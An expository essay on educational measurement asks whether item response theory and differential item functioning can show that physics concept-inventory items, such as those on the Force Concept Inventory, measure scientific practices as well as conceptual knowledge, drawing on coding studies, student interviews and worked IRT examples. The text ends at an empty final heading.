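# Can item response theory and differential item functioning show that test items measure scientific practices?

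## Concept inventories, scientific practices and test validity

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of scientific understanding whose wrong options are based on common student misconceptions. Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2019), in *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories*, count more than 60 in physics and astronomy, using a broad definition that includes a few tests with written answers. Teachers usually give the test at the start and end of a course and use the difference in scores as a measure of what the class has learned.

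One well-known item describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car and offers five statements about the forces between them. The correct statement is that each vehicle exerts the same force on the other. A student who picks it may know Newton's third law, which says that when one object pushes on another, the other pushes back equally hard, and may have recognised the collision as a case of it. The student may instead have worked out the answer by sketching each vehicle separately, marking the forces on it and asking what would follow if the forces between the vehicles were unequal. The student may also have remembered the answer from class, or guessed.

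The answer sheet shows the same mark in every case. A teacher who only wants to know whether the class understands the concept can tolerate some of this ambiguity, but it matters much more to one who wants to know whether students can use the concept, for example to build a model or argue from evidence. Test researchers have two statistical tools for analyzing many answer sheets at once. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a right answer from properties of the respondent and the item. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when respondents from different groups, matched on the measured ability, differ in their success on an item. It is an open question whether either tool can show that an item measures scientific practices as well as knowledge of the concept.

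### How developers build a concept inventory

Developers of concept inventories start with open-ended questions. They collect what students write or say about a topic, look for patterns in the mistakes, and turn the most common ones into wrong options, keeping the students' own wording. They then interview a fresh group of students, who talk through their thinking on each question, to check that those who choose the right option do so for the right reasons. Experts in the discipline check that the questions matter and that the official answers are correct. After revising the test, the developers give it to large numbers of students, examine the statistics and revise again. Madsen and colleagues point out that students often score lower on these tests than they would by guessing blindly, because the wrong options appeal to them.

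The best-known product of this approach is the test that Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published for physics teachers in *Force Concept Inventory* (1992). They divided the Newtonian concept of force into six parts: kinematics (the description of motion), Newton's three laws, the way forces add, and the kinds of force. One table matches right options to these parts, and a second lists 28 misconceptions with the wrong options that suggest each. On the truck-and-car item, one wrong option suggests the belief that greater mass means greater force, and another suggests the belief that obstacles exert no force and merely get in the way.

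About half the questions came from an older test, the Mechanics Diagnostic. Because that test had already been validated, Hestenes and colleagues thought formal validation of the new one unnecessary, but Swackhamer still interviewed 20 students from Wells's classes. Students who held the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a non-Newtonian option, but it was "fairly common" for students to pick the Newtonian option for non-Newtonian reasons. Hestenes and colleagues therefore advised teachers to read a score as an upper bound on a student's understanding, except perhaps when it is above about 80%.

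Question 19 is an example of this. It was meant to test how forces add, but a high percentage of students got it right, and the developers saw on reflection that a student could reach the right answer from the mistaken belief that the stronger force wins. They warned against giving much weight to any single item and argued that only someone who really thinks in Newtonian terms gives Newtonian answers consistently. That is a reasonable defence of the total score as a measure of one broad concept. It gives much less support to a claim that a particular item measures arguing from evidence, because that claim is about the item itself.

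Hestenes also interviewed 16 first-year graduate students, three of whom had missed a third-law question about two vehicles. When Hestenes had these three draw the forces on each vehicle and on the pair together, none could do it correctly. With some questioning, all three came to see that unequal forces between the vehicles would make the pair speed up with nothing outside pushing it. In the interview they were drawing a model and testing a claim against its consequences, and a multiple-choice answer records neither.

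### Practices, crosscutting concepts and core ideas

Science educators' standard vocabulary for this difference comes from *A Framework for K-12 Science Education* (2012), a report by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The framework divides what US students should learn in science by the end of high school into three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Entries |
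|---|---|---|
| Scientific and engineering practices | What scientists and engineers do with knowledge | Asking questions and defining problems; developing and using models; planning and carrying out investigations; analysing and interpreting data; using mathematics and computational thinking; constructing explanations and designing solutions; arguing from evidence; obtaining, evaluating and communicating information |
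| Crosscutting concepts | Ideas that apply across the sciences | Patterns; cause and effect; scale, proportion and quantity; systems and system models; energy and matter; structure and function; stability and change |
| Disciplinary core ideas | Foundational concepts of a discipline | Thirteen in all. The four in the physical sciences are matter and its interactions; motion and stability; energy; waves and their applications |

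A core idea had to meet at least two of four criteria: broad importance, usefulness as a tool for investigating harder problems, a connection to students' lives or to public concerns, and enough depth to study over several school years. The National Research Council chose the word "practices" over "skills" because each practice requires its own knowledge as well as skill, so even the definition of a practice does not fully separate knowing from doing.

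The Council also wanted schools to teach and assess the three dimensions together. Under the Next Generation Science Standards, which teams from 26 states developed from the *Framework*, second-graders should be able to argue with evidence that some changes caused by heating or cooling are reversible and others are not. The practice is argument, the core idea concerns how substances change, and the crosscutting concept is cause and effect. The Council's follow-up volume, *Developing Assessments for the Next Generation Science Standards* (2014), concluded that test developers need tasks in which students carry out a practice while working with core ideas and crosscutting concepts. Such tasks will generally need several linked questions. The committee doubted that tasks testing practices in strict isolation would be very meaningful.

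Its first worked example comes from a middle-school unit on the human body. Students have learned that exhaled air contains less oxygen than the air in the room, and must explain in writing where the oxygen goes, what uses it and why, giving a claim, evidence and reasoning. One eighth-grader cited a class experiment in which a burning cashew heated some water, and argued that the body likewise "burns" food with oxygen to get energy. Writing such an explanation is far closer to scientific work than answering a multiple-choice question. But the four levels of the scoring guide differ in how complete the science is, from a generic remark about survival to a full account of matter and energy, and none of them mentions the quality of the evidence. Taken literally, the guide would allow a student to earn top marks by reciting the chemistry of respiration without supporting it with an argument.

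Integrating practices with core ideas makes sense as an aim for teaching, but it complicates measurement. If a practice always appears with a core idea, a wrong answer may come from a lack of either one. Students' abilities in the two may also be correlated simply because good courses teach both. A more basic problem is that existing inventories contain few practices. Laverty and Caballero (2017), in *What are we assessing?*, found core ideas in questions carrying 73% of the points on the Force Concept Inventory, and practices in questions carrying 7%.

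### Construct validity and its evidence

Psychologists call the unobservable attribute that a test is supposed to measure its construct. Examples include a grasp of Newton's third law and the ability to argue from evidence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the usual authority on validity, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education and last revised in 2014. It attributes validity to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. The Force Concept Inventory could therefore be a sound measure of the force concept but a poor measure of scientific argument.

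A test can fail to measure part of its construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. It can also measure something other than the construct, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. Hestenes and colleagues found this second problem when they interviewed 16 graduate students. Ten had moderate to severe difficulty with the English text, often because they overlooked small words such as prepositions. The developers dropped two otherwise interesting questions that students misread more often than not.

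The *Standards* list five kinds of validity evidence. Chiu (2016) summarises them in *Using Explanatory Item Response Models to Evaluate Complex Scientific Tasks*, which evaluates a test of science knowledge and argumentation.

Evidence of *content* concerns how well the items match the construct. Experts usually supply it by comparing the items with a written description of what the test should cover. They can establish that an item gives students an opportunity to argue from evidence, but they cannot tell from the item alone whether students do so.

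Evidence of *response process* concerns how respondents arrive at an answer. For a test of scientific reasoning, Chiu recommends interviewing a sample of the intended students to check that they use scientific reasoning on the items. Researchers can also study response times, eye movements or successive drafts of a written answer. The *Standards* give the example of a mathematical reasoning test, whose developer needs to know whether people are reasoning about the material or following a routine that works only on those particular items.

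A test does not need evidence of process when the construct is just the ability to solve the problem and several routes to the solution are equally good. When the construct is a scientific practice, however, the route is a large part of it. Someone who repeats a sound argument from memory has produced the right words without doing what the item is supposed to measure. It is therefore hard to see how a developer could support a claim about practices without some evidence of process.

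Evidence of *internal structure* concerns the relations among the items. If the developers believe a test measures one attribute, the pattern of right and wrong answers should be consistent with a single underlying attribute. If they believe it measures core ideas and practices separately, the pattern should show some sign of that separation.

Evidence from *relations to other variables* comes from outside the test. In Chiu's example, a test of scientific reasoning should correlate more strongly with a test of general science ability than with a test of general mathematics ability. For an item said to measure argument, a natural check would be whether students who answer it correctly also write better arguments elsewhere.

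Evidence about *consequences* concerns what happens when people use the scores. Laverty and Caballero worry that inventories in general may push teaching towards concepts and away from practices, because physics departments judge new teaching methods by students' gains on these tests.

IRT and DIF mainly provide evidence about a test's internal structure. Both use a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. In the simplest case, each cell contains a one for a correct answer or a zero for an incorrect one. A DIF analysis also labels each respondent's group. An analyst can use this table to find that responses to certain items are correlated, or that one item is unexpectedly hard for a particular group. But a student who reasoned to the correct answer and a student who remembered it both get a one, so their scores on that item don't show which of them reasoned.

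Item response theory and differential item functioning can still provide some evidence that items measure a scientific practice. The *Standards* allow that researchers can draw inferences about process from the relations among parts of a test. If the items that experts had marked as calling for argument behaved differently from all the rest, that would be a clue. But other things could produce the same pattern. For example, items that call for argument may also be longer, and so harder for weak readers. The *Standards* also state that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation does not reduce the need for evidence on the other parts. How far a statistical pattern can help identify a practice, and what a developer must add to it, depend on the details of the models and the results they have produced.

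The same question now arises for AI systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly report a high score on a set of mathematics problems as if it were the ability to reason mathematically. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) raises the objection that many of these tests, known as benchmarks, do not clearly establish that success requires the ability in question.

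## When an item calls for a scientific practice

A claim that an item measures a scientific practice can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the item calls for the practice, that students carry it out when they answer, or that students who are better at it score higher.

A test item might show a graph of a cart's speed and require students to say what force acts on the cart. This item calls for the practice of interpreting data. If every student in a class reads the graph correctly, and those who miss the item do so because they think a steady speed needs a steady force, then they all carry out the practice, but their scores depend on what they know about Newton's laws. A teacher couldn't use those scores to find out who is better at interpreting data. Students in another class may have seen the same graph in a lecture and remember the answer, so they can answer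 the item without interpreting data at all.

### What a coder can tell from the item

The finding that practices account for 7% of the points on the Force Concept Inventory describes what the items ask for. It comes from the Three-Dimensional Learning Assessment Protocol, or 3D-LAP, a coding scheme for introductory college courses in biology, chemistry and physics. Laverty, Underwood and colleagues built it at Michigan State University and described the process in *Characterizing College Science Assessments* (2016). They drafted criteria from the descriptions in the National Research Council's *Framework*, tried them on real exam and textbook questions, and revised them wherever they didn't match the team's understanding of a practice.

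To count as involving a core idea, a question has to match only one entry in a list. The rule for practices is much stricter. Each practice has between two and four criteria, and a question must meet all of them. For a multiple-choice question, the criteria for constructing explanations and arguing from evidence are:

1. The question presents an event, observation or phenomenon.
2. It states a claim about the phenomenon or has the student choose one.
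3. It has the student choose scientific principles or evidence in support of the claim.
4. It has the student choose the reasoning that connects the support to the claim.

The criteria for written-answer items parallel those for multiple-choice items, except that students must supply what they would otherwise select. Laverty and colleagues consider selecting weak evidence of a practice, and included criteria for it only because large courses rely on multiple-choice exams.

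The *Framework* lists explanation and argument as separate practices. The team merged them because it could not write criteria that distinguished them across the questions it had collected. It also narrowed or dropped other practices. For example, the multiple-choice version has no criteria for asking questions, because the closest task the team could find was choosing which of several questions is scientific. A student could do that without being able to come up with a good question.

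Laverty and Caballero illustrate the criteria with two items from the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA), a multiple-choice test for second-semester physics. Item 19 is about the difference in electric potential between two points in a metal. Each option states the difference and adds a few words, which in the correct option are about the electric field. The student has to choose a claim, so the item meets the second criterion. It fails the other three because the metal is an idealised model rather than a real situation, most options mention no scientific principle, and none gives reasoning that links a principle to the claim. Laverty and Caballero acknowledge that a student may well reason from the electric field to the potential, but the question does not require this.

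Item 7 concerns an electrically charged wall and a neutral rubber sheet, which the coders judged to be a real-world scenario. Each option describes what happens to the sheet and gives a possible reason. The student has to make a claim about whether the wall affects the sheet, and most options name a principle, such as repulsion or polarization (a slight shift of the charges inside the rubber), and connect it to the claim. The item therefore meets all four criteria.

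These items differ largely in how the developers wrote the options. If item 19 were about a real piece of wire and gave a reason with every option, it would pass too, but students might think about it exactly as before. Item 7 lets the student choose the claim, the principle and the reasoning with a single mark, so someone who remembers that "polarization" goes with neutral objects could find the right option without connecting them. Laverty and Caballero say only that item 7's evidence of the practice is as good as a multiple-choice question can provide.

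They applied the protocol to four widely used physics inventories and weighted each question by the points it carries.

| Inventory | Core idea | Crosscutting concept | Practice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force Concept Inventory (FCI) | 73% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE) | 74% | 60% | 28% | 9% |
| Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism (CSEM) | 94% | 22% | 6% | 3% |
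| Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA) | 83% | 17% | 13% | 7% |

*Share of points on questions that could elicit each dimension, from Laverty and Caballero.*

On the 30-question FCI, 7% is two questions. The FMCE covers similar mechanics and has four times the share, so the multiple-choice format alone does not exclude practices. Laverty and Caballero conclude that practices appear in less than 25% of the questions on every inventory, but their own figure for the FMCE is higher. Only three of the protocol's seven practices appear anywhere in the four tests. Explanation and argument, which count as one practice, appear on the FMCE and the BEMA, and mathematical thinking appears on those two and the CSEM. Data analysis appears only on the FCI and is the only practice there, so no FCI question, including the one about the truck and the car, met the four criteria above.

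Laverty coded every question and Caballero coded a random quarter of them. Their agreement on whether a question involved any practice was 0.93 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.91 for core ideas and 0.79 for crosscutting concepts. They preferred AC1 to the more familiar Cohen's kappa because kappa behaves erratically when a code is very rare or very common. The agreement on practices is high, but it is weaker support for the claim that a particular item calls for argument. The coders counted as agreeing if both saw a practice, even if they saw different ones. And since few questions involve a practice, most of the agreement must be about questions that have none.

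College exams also have few questions that call for a scientific practice. *Undergraduate Biology Lecture Courses Predominantly Test Facts about Science* (2024) reports on 4,337 questions from 111 biology exams at 100 US institutions. Only 7% of the questions met the criteria for a practice, while 59% met those for a core idea, and about a third of the exams had no practice questions. The instructors had volunteered, many through biology education societies, so typical exams may contain even fewer practice questions.

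Part of the shortage comes from strict coding. Some biology questions met most of the criteria for a practice but didn't ask for reasoning, so they counted as having no practice. This can happen even when a question has students use a model or do a calculation. Laverty and colleagues had the same problem and tried a category for "implicit" practices, but they dropped it because they wanted to help instructors write questions that ask for the whole practice. That choice is sensible for writing exams, but when the coding is used to describe existing exams, the 7% includes only questions that ask for a complete practice. More questions may ask for part of one.

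The biology study also found that exams with more points on practices had more points on what educators call higher-order thinking, such as analysis and evaluation (correlation 0.88). But coders assigned both labels by reading the questions and answer keys, so the correlation doesn't show how students reached their answers, and they might answer many of these questions from memory.

Neither coding study analysed student responses. The protocol's developers say they judge whether a task has the potential to elicit evidence of a practice, and do not claim that students will respond as intended. Weaver, Worline and colleagues have since used the protocol in introductory laboratory courses, again to look for that potential.

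### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Researchers can only find out what students do by asking them. *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews with 16 students at three Japanese universities, who took the FCI and then explained each answer. A right answer counted as a false positive if the student did not understand the concept behind it.

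On three questions that stood out, some students chose the correct answer for the wrong reason. In questions 6 and 7, students have to predict the path of a ball once nothing holds it on a curve. In question 7, the ball is steel and swings in a horizontal circle on a string that breaks. Some students picked the correct path because they believed a force was still pushing the ball that way, although the question is meant to test whether they understand that an object needs no such force to keep moving. In question 16, a car pushes a truck at constant speed, and the correct answer is that the two vehicles push on each other equally hard, as Newton's third law requires. Some students chose this answer because they thought the forces must balance when the speed is constant. That reasoning confuses the forces on one object with the forces between two, and it would lead to a wrong answer if the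 car were speeding up.

Yasuda and colleagues then estimated how common such answers are. They wrote subquestions that test each piece of the required understanding separately. For question 7, one subquestion asks for the direction of the force on the ball just after the string breaks, and the other asks for the direction of its velocity. They counted a right answer to the original question as genuine only if the student also got all its subquestions right. They did the same for questions 6 and 16, and for question 5, where they had found no clearly wrong reasoning in the interviews. They collected 1,110 valid responses from four universities.

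Among students who scored 15 out of 30, 57% had a false positive on question 6, meaning they answered it correctly but missed at least one of its subquestions. The figure was 62% for question 7, 55% for question 16 and 11% for question 5. These percentages include students who got the question wrong, so the rates among those who got it right must be at least as high. On average, students with this score earned about 1.85 points from false positives across the four questions. False positives mattered less among the strongest students, making up about 2% of the total at a perfect score.

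The method can miss a false positive when a student guesses a subquestion correctly, and it can wrongly count one when a student misreads a subquestion. Yasuda and colleagues expect the first error to be more common, so they regard their estimate as conservative. The low figure for question 5 needs some care, because few mid-scoring students answer it correctly, which limits how many false positives there can be among them.

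Estimates for the whole test are less reliable. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues used 500 students' answers to question 5 and its subquestions to estimate the error on the 26 questions that had no subquestions. They concluded that the true score can be less than half the raw score. This would be startling if it held up, but it relies on one question to represent 26 others.

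Interviews about a different set of questions suggest a milder problem. *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) breaks down ten students' answers to four questions about a rocket in space. The students gave 26 right answers, and the interviewers judged 23 of them to be sound. One of the other three was a guess by a student who could not imagine outer space. The remaining two were answers to question 23, about the rocket's path after its engine stops. One student said that a forward force keeps acting with the engine off. The other spoke of adding the engine's force to the rocket's sideways motion. This student may have meant adding two velocities, but the interviewers went by the student's words and counted the answer as a false positive. There was also one false negative, from a student who understood the physics but picked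 a wrong path because two of the drawings looked too similar.

*The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory* (Rebello and Zollman, 2004) compared four FCI questions with open-ended versions and found that similar percentages of students answered correctly. So the multiple-choice options do not seem to lead many students to a right answer they could not have produced themselves. But a student who believes in a forward force can write down the correct path as easily as tick it, so similar percentages don't rule out false positives.

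This work measures how often the false positives that the FCI's developers had already noticed occur, and the rate varies widely between questions in the same test. Yasuda and colleagues doubt that item response theory in its current form can separate the genuine right answers from the false ones. However, these researchers were checking whether students understood a concept, not whether they carried out a practice. The student who said that the forces on the truck and car are equal because the speed is constant made an argument, though a bad one, by backing a claim with a principle. Another student might remember the third law, pass every subquestion and never make an argument. The first student is a false positive for the concept and the second a genuine positive, but a researcher interested in argument might want to swap those labels.

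### Items built to combine a practice with a core idea

The FCI's developers never set out to measure practices, so it may be fairer to look at tasks designed to measure them. In *Assessment feedback*, Jambuge, Rainey and colleagues (2020) tried one such task on 32 students in an advanced thermal physics course. It combined the practice of using mathematics with the concept of entropy. Students had to work out which way heat flows between two substances in contact, given how the entropy of each depends on its temperature. Heat flows in the direction that increases the total entropy. The researchers built the task using the 3D-LAP, so it calls for the practice by design.

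The students wrote out their solutions, and the researchers rated them from 0 to 4. Nine students (28%) earned a 4, which required the principle, a correct mathematical relation or graph, accurate working where needed, and the direction of heat flow. Twelve (38%) received a 1 for relating entropy to temperature without tying this to the principle. Eight more (25%) received a 0. A task can therefore ask explicitly for a practice and still get only fragments of it from most of the class. Even written work leaves out what students consider and reject, and Jambuge and colleagues propose think-aloud interviews as a next step.

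On the rating scale, a student who stated the principle but did no mathematics received a 2, one point more than the twelve students who did some mathematics without the principle. Jambuge and colleagues ordered the scale this way to reward coherent problem solving, which in their view starts from the right concept. As a result, a student who uses more mathematics can receive a lower score on a task built for "using mathematics".

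The same issue arises in a later project by some of the same researchers. Laverty, Sirnoorkar and colleagues (2022), in *A New Paradigm for Research-Based Assessment Development*, describe a thermal physics test that they are designing around statements of what students should be able to do. In their worked example, students construct an argument about changes in the internal energy of a system. The sample rubric entry gives partial credit to a student who mentions either heat or work, but not both. That distinction is about the science and not the argument, as are the levels in the National Research Council's scoring guide for the oxygen task. Other parts of the rubric may capture the quality of the argument, and at least one part has to if scores are to vary with skill in arguing.

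Laverty and colleagues also point out that when a student produces a good argument about internal energy, it is evidence that the student can do so. If the student doesn't produce one, the developers conclude only that they lack this evidence, because the student could have failed for many reasons other than inability.

Classroom observations are consistent with this. Tekkumru Kisa, Schunn and colleagues studied video of classes working on a demanding biology task that its designers had aligned with the Next Generation Science Standards. They identified many ways students' thinking can fall short of the level and kind such a task aims for. Those students had a teacher to help them, whereas students taking a test have only the wording of the question to prompt them.

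### A separate ability or an integrated one

Whether the entropy rubric is flawed depends on what "measures a practice" means, and researchers use the phrase in two ways. On one reading, a practice is a separate ability, so some people are better than others at arguing from evidence across topics. On the other, it is the ability to use a particular core idea in a scientific way, for example to argue about energy. Harris, Krajcik and colleagues (2016) design tasks to measure this combined proficiency, which Laverty, Sirnoorkar and colleagues call "knowledge-in-use". The National Research Council's doubts about testing practices in isolation also fit the second reading.

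If argument is a separate ability, it is a mistake for a measure of using mathematics to rank a student who uses no mathematics above one who uses some. That ranking is defensible if the measure is meant to capture argument and mathematics combined, because neither student has shown the combination and the ranking only reflects who is closer to it.

The readings also predict different data. Suppose a test contains pairs of items on several topics, where both items in a pair involve the same core idea but one asks only for the correct physics and the other also asks for an argument. Some students will do well on the plain item about energy and badly on the one that asks for an argument. If arguing is a separate ability, these students should also tend to do badly on the argument items about forces and electricity, even when they know the physics. If the ability is integrated, a student who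 cannot yet argue about energy may argue well about forces, and difficulty with argument in one topic should do little to predict difficulty in the next.

A teaching experiment could also distinguish between the two readings. If a teacher spent several weeks on argument in a unit about energy, a separate ability would predict higher scores on argument items about other topics too, provided the class already knew those topics but had not practised arguing about them, whereas an integrated ability would predict gains mainly on energy items. Students might also transfer only some of the skill to other topics.

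An item's practice demand may also make no difference, so that the item measures only the core idea. Success on the plain items should then predict success on the argument items as well as any measurement could, apart from chance and a general difference in difficulty. In principle, fitting models to response data makes it easy to distinguish this case from one where the practice is a separate ability, but it is much harder to distinguish it from one where the practice and the core idea form an integrated ability. If good teaching develops students' knowledge of energy and their ability to argue about it together, the two kinds of item will rank students in nearly the same order, just as they would if the argument items tested only knowledge.

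When an analysis finds no separate dimension for practices, developers who favour the integrated reading can fairly reply that they never expected one. But the analysis would give the same result if students ignored the invitation to argue and answered from what they know. To rule that out, the developers would need to know what students did when answering the items.

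## What a fitted item response model says about an item

Developers can rarely interview students about every item, but they usually have hundreds or thousands of answer sheets. Fitting an item response model to those sheets gives each item a curve showing how the probability of success changes with ability. A good curve does not show that the item measures what its author intended.

### The curve for a single item

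The simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, uses one number for each student and one for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of a right answer, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

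The two-parameter logistic model lets items differ in steepness as well:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new parameter, a, is the item's discrimination. A larger a makes the curve rise more steeply around b. The Rasch model is the special case in which a equals 1 for every item.

If an item has a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, then a(θ − b) is 0.6 for a student with θ = 1. Since exp(−0.6) is about 0.55, the student's chance of a right answer is 1/1.55, or about 0.65. For a student with θ = 0, the chance is about 0.35.

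Analysts cannot observe θ, so they usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A program then searches for the item parameters that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

Even the 0.65 can be read in two ways, and one sitting of a test can't show which is right. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden describe both readings of such a probability in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. It may describe each student at that ability, who would get the item right 65 times in 100 if someone could wipe the student's memory between attempts. Or it may describe the group of students at that ability, of whom 65 in every 100 would certainly get the item right and the other 35 would certainly get it wrong.

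An analyst who uses the two-parameter model can accommodate an item whose slope differs from the others by estimating a separate slope for it. Users of the Rasch model instead treat the item's poor fit as a fault in the test and revise the test. Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, adopt the Rasch approach for their new inventory because they want a comparison between two students not to depend on which items the students answered. That aim is sensible, but it gives a developer a reason to remove a poorly fitting item even if it is the only one that calls for an argument.

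### What the model assumes

*Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, by Wang and Bao (2010), is a useful real case. They analyzed the answers of 2,802 students who took the FCI in the second week of a mechanics course at Ohio State University. They used a three-parameter model, which adds a floor, c, to the curve because very weak students sometimes pick the right option:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−1.7a(θ − b)))

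The constant 1.7 only changes the units of a, so multiplying their discrimination values by 1.7 makes them comparable with the 1.2 above.

All three models assume monotonicity, meaning that the chance of a right answer never falls as ability rises. To check this, an analyst can group students by ability and plot the share of each group who got the item right. Wang and Bao did so with 56 groups of about 50 students. A dip in the middle of the plot would suggest that the assumption fails for that item, which could happen if a half-learned rule leads students of middle ability to a wrong option that weaker students ignore.

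Another assumption is local independence, which means that among students of the same ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. If these students have a 65% chance of getting one item right and a 50% chance on another, about 33% should get both right. Analysts check the assumption by looking for pairs of items on which students succeed or fail together more often than the model predicts. Wang and Bao did not test pairs because they took local independence to follow from their finding that a single ability explained the answers.

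Later evidence suggests that the assumption fails on the FCI. In *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018) analyzed 4,716 tests taken at the end of a course at another US university. They found that much of the statistical structure came from blocks of questions that share a scenario and from pairs of very similar questions. A student who misreads a shared scenario may lose several points, regardless of what they know about forces.

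The analyst also has to assume how many abilities, or dimensions, the items measure. The formulas above assume one, while other models allow several. The usual check is to calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix for the items, which measure how much of the variation each underlying pattern accounts for. Wang and Bao write that a dominant eigenvalue should be ten times the others. Theirs was about five times the others, and they still judged a single dimension reasonable. That is a generous reading of their own standard, though one strong common dimension is clearly present.

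The results of such statistical checks can also differ from expert judgment. In *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests* (Ackerman, Gierl and Walker, 2003), two experienced reviewers examined a 35-item mathematics test from Alberta. They judged that all the items required general mathematical ability and that six also required spatial ability. Ackerman and colleagues then analyzed the answers of 6,000 ninth-graders with DETECT, a program that looks for groups of items that go together. Its index was 0.13, where a value below 0.10 counts as one-dimensional and a value above 1 as strongly multidimensional. The six items never formed a group of their own. This could mean that students solved them without spatial reasoning, or that students who were good at mathematics were also good at spatial reasoning.

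Finally, the item parameters should be the same for every group the test will compare. An analyst can estimate them separately for, say, men and women, put the estimates on a common scale and look for differences, which are called differential item functioning.

### Fit, discrimination and information

Item fit measures how closely the curve follows the data. The analyst divides students into groups by estimated ability, compares the share who answered correctly in each group with the share the curve predicts, and combines the gaps into one number. A poor fit means the curve has the wrong shape for that item. The cause might be an error in the answer key, or students approaching the item in different ways.

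Wang and Bao found no serious misfit in any of the 30 questions, but the statistic they report may fail to detect some real misfit. It should average about 1 if the model is correct and the answers differ from the curve only by chance. All 30 of their values are below 1, and eleven are below 0.3.

Discrimination varied much more. On question 13, the estimated chance of a correct answer is about 16% for an average student and about 90% for a student one standard deviation above average. On question 29, the chances are about 57% and 69%. A curve this flat means that success depends little on whatever the other questions measure in common. The wording may be ambiguous, or the question may measure something else.

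An item with low discrimination could still measure a scientific practice. Suppose a developer adds two good items on arguing from evidence to 28 items on knowledge of forces. If skill in arguing is largely separate from that knowledge, the new items will have flat curves, because the other 28 dominate the estimate of θ. A developer who then drops the items with the lowest discrimination will remove the only ones that measured the practice.

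A very steep curve can be misleading. The three FCI questions with the steepest curves (5, 13 and 18) all require students to identify the forces on a moving object, and all include a tempting wrong answer that adds a force in the direction of motion. Their slopes may partly reflect this shared feature, in which case they overstate how well the questions measure understanding of Newtonian mechanics as a whole.

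Test information describes how precisely a test measures students at a given ability. In the two-parameter model, each item contributes a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a right answer at that ability. Test information is the sum of these contributions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of that sum. Thirty copies of the item in the earlier example would give a standard error of 0.30 at θ = 0.5 and 0.72 at θ = −2. Low information usually means that the items are too easy or too hard for those students, or that their curves are flat. High information means that the test measures θ precisely, but it does not show what θ represents.

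### Why a good curve doesn't identify the construct

Yasuda and colleagues found that false positives on the FCI were common on questions 6, 7 and 16 and much rarer on question 5. This difference lets us test the inference that an item measures the intended construct if it fits the model and discriminates.

In Wang and Bao's analysis, questions 6, 7 and 16 are among the four with the smallest misfit of the 30 questions, and question 5 has the third-largest misfit. This comparison needs caution because the students came from different countries, the fit statistic is doubtful and flat curves are easy to fit. But item fit clearly did not reveal the problem.

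Discrimination was more informative. It was 2.16 for question 5 but only 0.59, 0.59 and 0.87 for the other three. A careful developer might have taken the low values as a reason to interview students, but could not have learned from them what was wrong, because several questions with no known problem of this kind have equally low values.

Question 16 also has the highest floor, at 34%. Wang and Bao call this floor, c, the guessing parameter, but blind guessing among five options would succeed only 20% of the time. A better explanation is the mistaken idea about balanced forces that Yasuda and colleagues heard from some students, which can lead to the right answer. The parameter estimates how often weak students succeed, and calling this guessing is an analyst's interpretation.

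Calling θ "ability" is also an interpretation. The formulas contain nothing about force, argument or physics. In a one-dimensional model, θ is whatever variable makes the answers to different items independent of each other, so its content depends on what the items have in common. An analyst could rename it "test-wiseness" without changing any estimate. In Wang and Bao's data, θ was almost exactly a rescaled total score (R² = 0.994), so it was not a purer quantity than the marks themselves. Borsboom and colleagues argue more generally that giving a latent variable theoretical content requires an inference beyond the data and the mathematics.

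Wood showed in 1978 that coin tosses fit the Rasch model perfectly if heads are scored as right answers. Nobody thinks this reveals an ability to toss heads, so fit alone proves very little. But the example doesn't refute the inference from fit and discrimination together, because coin tossers don't differ in ability, and the coins would therefore have a discrimination of zero in a two-parameter model.

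Good discrimination is not enough either, as a different example shows. Suppose there are two sets of three items. The recall items require students to reproduce statements from a textbook. The argument items present force-sensor readings from colliding carts and explain all the physics needed. Students must then choose the claim that the readings support and the reason they support it. Every item has discrimination a = 1.2.

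| Recall item | Argument item | b | P at θ = −1 | P at θ = 0 | P at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's third law | Clear readings from one collision | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Newton's first law | Scattered readings from several collisions | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| The definition of impulse | Scattered readings, one of which seems to contradict the rest | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

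Suppose students at one school take three recall items and students at another take three argument items. The recall items measure how much physics students remember, the argument items measure how well they argue from data, and both attributes follow the same normal distribution. Each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers then has the same probability in both schools. Fit, discrimination, information and the correlations between items will therefore agree, apart from sampling error, so an analyst could not tell from the unlabeled data which school took which items.

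If the same students took all six items, and memory and argument were only weakly related, the items would separate into two groups. But the analyst would still have to read the items, or watch students answer them, to find out which group involved argument.

The example is contrived, and real recall and argument items would seldom match this closely. But if both constructs can produce the same curves, the curves can't justify inferring one construct rather than the other.

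### What would count as proof

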